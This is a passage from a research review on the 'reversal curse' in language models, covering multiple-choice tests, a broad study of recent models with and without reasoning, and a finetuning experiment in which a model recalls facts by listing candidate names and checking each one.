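The Pangolin experiment is a harder case. Models learned from separate documents who made the chatbot and what language it used, and then answered in German. *Latent learning* discusses this as an apparent exception, but suggests that a chain of associations may have been enough and notes that success rates in such studies are usually low. Its own results with the animal hierarchy support a role for association. When related things shared many properties, a model without retrieval did fairly well even on reversals. It did worse when the wrong answers came from the same branch of the hierarchy as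 the right one, so that shared properties no longer distinguished them.

### Choosing a name from a list

Multiple-choice questions seem to offer better evidence that the reverse fact is in the weights, because they supply a name but not the fact. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) finetuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights on Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, then asked them open questions and questions with four options. The table gives the range across the models. Each reply to an open question was scored by how much of the right answer's wording it contained.

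| Order in training | Asked for | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Name | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Description | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |
| Description first | Name | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

The second row seems to show that the fact is stored but out of reach, because the models usually recognised the name but almost never produced it on their own.

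In the last row, models trained with the description first could usually name the person when asked directly, but did little better than chance when choosing the same name from four options. This suggests a different explanation, because the order in training shouldn't have mattered if the models had simply recognised that a name and a description belonged together.

Lin and colleagues found a likely reason by asking four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing an answer. Even when the question gave a description and asked for a name, the recalled fact usually began with a name from the options. This works if training put names first, because the model can recall each option's description in the forward direction, but it fails if training put descriptions first. For example, one model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", but wrote that Xavier Pendleton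 had composed it and chose him.

Recognising the right name among the options is therefore weak evidence that the model has stored a link from the description to the name, because it can start from each name and check whether the description fits. The last row also shows that a model can fail to retrieve a fact even in the direction it learned, if the form of the question leads it to start from the wrong end of the fact.

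Calderon and colleagues found that models had no particular trouble with reverse questions when they could choose from a list of answers. They conclude that models associate the two items in both directions and merely fail to recall the answer. But the models could also have checked each option in the forward direction. Their test for whether a fact is stored has the same limitation. It asks the model to complete the fact in its original order, so a model that stored the fact only in that direction would pass.

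### Reversal in recent models

Calderon and colleagues' study is the broadest recent test of reversal, covering 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with and without written reasoning. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote questions in both directions. For example, one article names the band Love and Money before its bassist, Bobby Paterson. The forward question asks who the bassist was, and the reverse question asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. A model got credit only if it answered two wordings of a question correctly more than half the time.

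The results for GPT-5, on facts it could complete in the original passage, were as follows:

| Direction | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 82.9% | about 95% |
| Reverse | 74% | about 93% |

Reasoning cut the gap from 9 percentage points to 2. The models trained to reason also became more consistent, giving the right answer in a larger share of their eight attempts, so the improvement didn't come only from trying more answers. Gemma 3 models, which lack such training, gave the right answer at least once for more questions when asked to reason step by step, but they gave it less consistently.

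The 9-point gap is far smaller than the one for invented people, but it doesn't mean that the reversal curse has nearly gone. "Forward" here refers to the order in one Wikipedia article. Other training texts may well have mentioned Paterson before the band, in which case the model saw the "reverse" order in training too. It is therefore unclear from the study whether the models can reverse facts or have simply seen them in both orders.

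Tests that control the order in which each fact is stated in training still find a severe failure in newer models. Jeon and colleagues saw it in Qwen-3.5, and *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* found it in Gemini 2.5 Flash. There seems to be no published test that teaches one of the strongest models of 2026 invented facts in a single order and then compares its answers with and without reasoning.

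### Listing candidates and checking them

The Gemini 2.5 Flash experiment shows how reasoning can produce a reverse answer without a reverse link. The researchers first finetuned the model on invented celebrities, including 120 prompts that asked for a name from the dataset, so that it could produce these names without a description. Another Gemini model then wrote examples of how to search one's memory, including guessing a name and checking it. After learning from these examples, the model practised on 30 people, was rewarded for correct answers, and was then tested on 30 others.

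In one successful attempt, the model had to name the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It first recalled Cassidy Hammond, an architect, and rejected that name. It considered more than 20 people, including a hoverboard racer, a novelist and an astronaut, before it reached Dominic Mullins and recalled that he was the diver. It checked each person by going from name to description, the same direction as in training.

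In the associative matrix from the section on the three accounts, each check calculates

score of candidate a = Φ(a)ᵀ W Φ(B)

where B is the description in the question. The score is 1 for the right name and 0 for all the others. The forward table therefore does contain enough information to answer the question, but only for a model that already has the right candidate to put in.

The method can fail if the model never generates the right name or makes a mistake when checking one. During its search for the diver, it named two different people as the author of the same series of mystery novels, though the examples it learned from did include deliberate errors, followed by corrections. Even rare mistakes add up over a long list. If the model accepts 2% of wrong names and the right one comes 60th, it reaches the right name only about 30% of the time (0.98⁵⁹).

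The reasoning model did clearly better than one with ordinary finetuning, and more attempts helped. But its accuracy on a single attempt was low, well below that of a model with the documents in its prompt. It did much better on questions it could answer by combining several facts, and on some of these it came close to the model with the documents. Unlike the benefit of added training text, this ability carried over to a second set of facts.

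It isn't clear how much of GPT-5's improvement comes from checking candidates. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) proposes two other ways reasoning can help with simple factual questions. The extra tokens give the model more room for calculation, much as filler does, and writing down related facts can make the answer easier to retrieve. Something like this must be helping GPT-5, because reasoning also added 12 points on forward questions, which don't require going through a list. It added 19 points on reverse questions. The additional 7 points could come from checking candidates, or from related facts helping more on harder questions.

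Models also don't necessarily search their memory well without being trained to. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling reasoning models to think step by step slightly improved their recall of facts but didn't help with mathematics. Further training also improved recall. Models that learned to reason mainly on problems whose answers can be calculated may have had little practice at using reasoning to recall a name.

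If a model does check candidates, the reversal failure remains even when it answers correctly. The description still doesn't lead directly to the name, and the model fails again if it has to answer immediately. Checking also takes more work as the number of possible names grows. Going through 120 invented celebrities is feasible, but a question about a real person could have millions of candidates, so the model needs clues to narrow them down. "Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three former members of Friends Again?" contains several clues, while "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" contains little beyond a surname that her son doesn't use.
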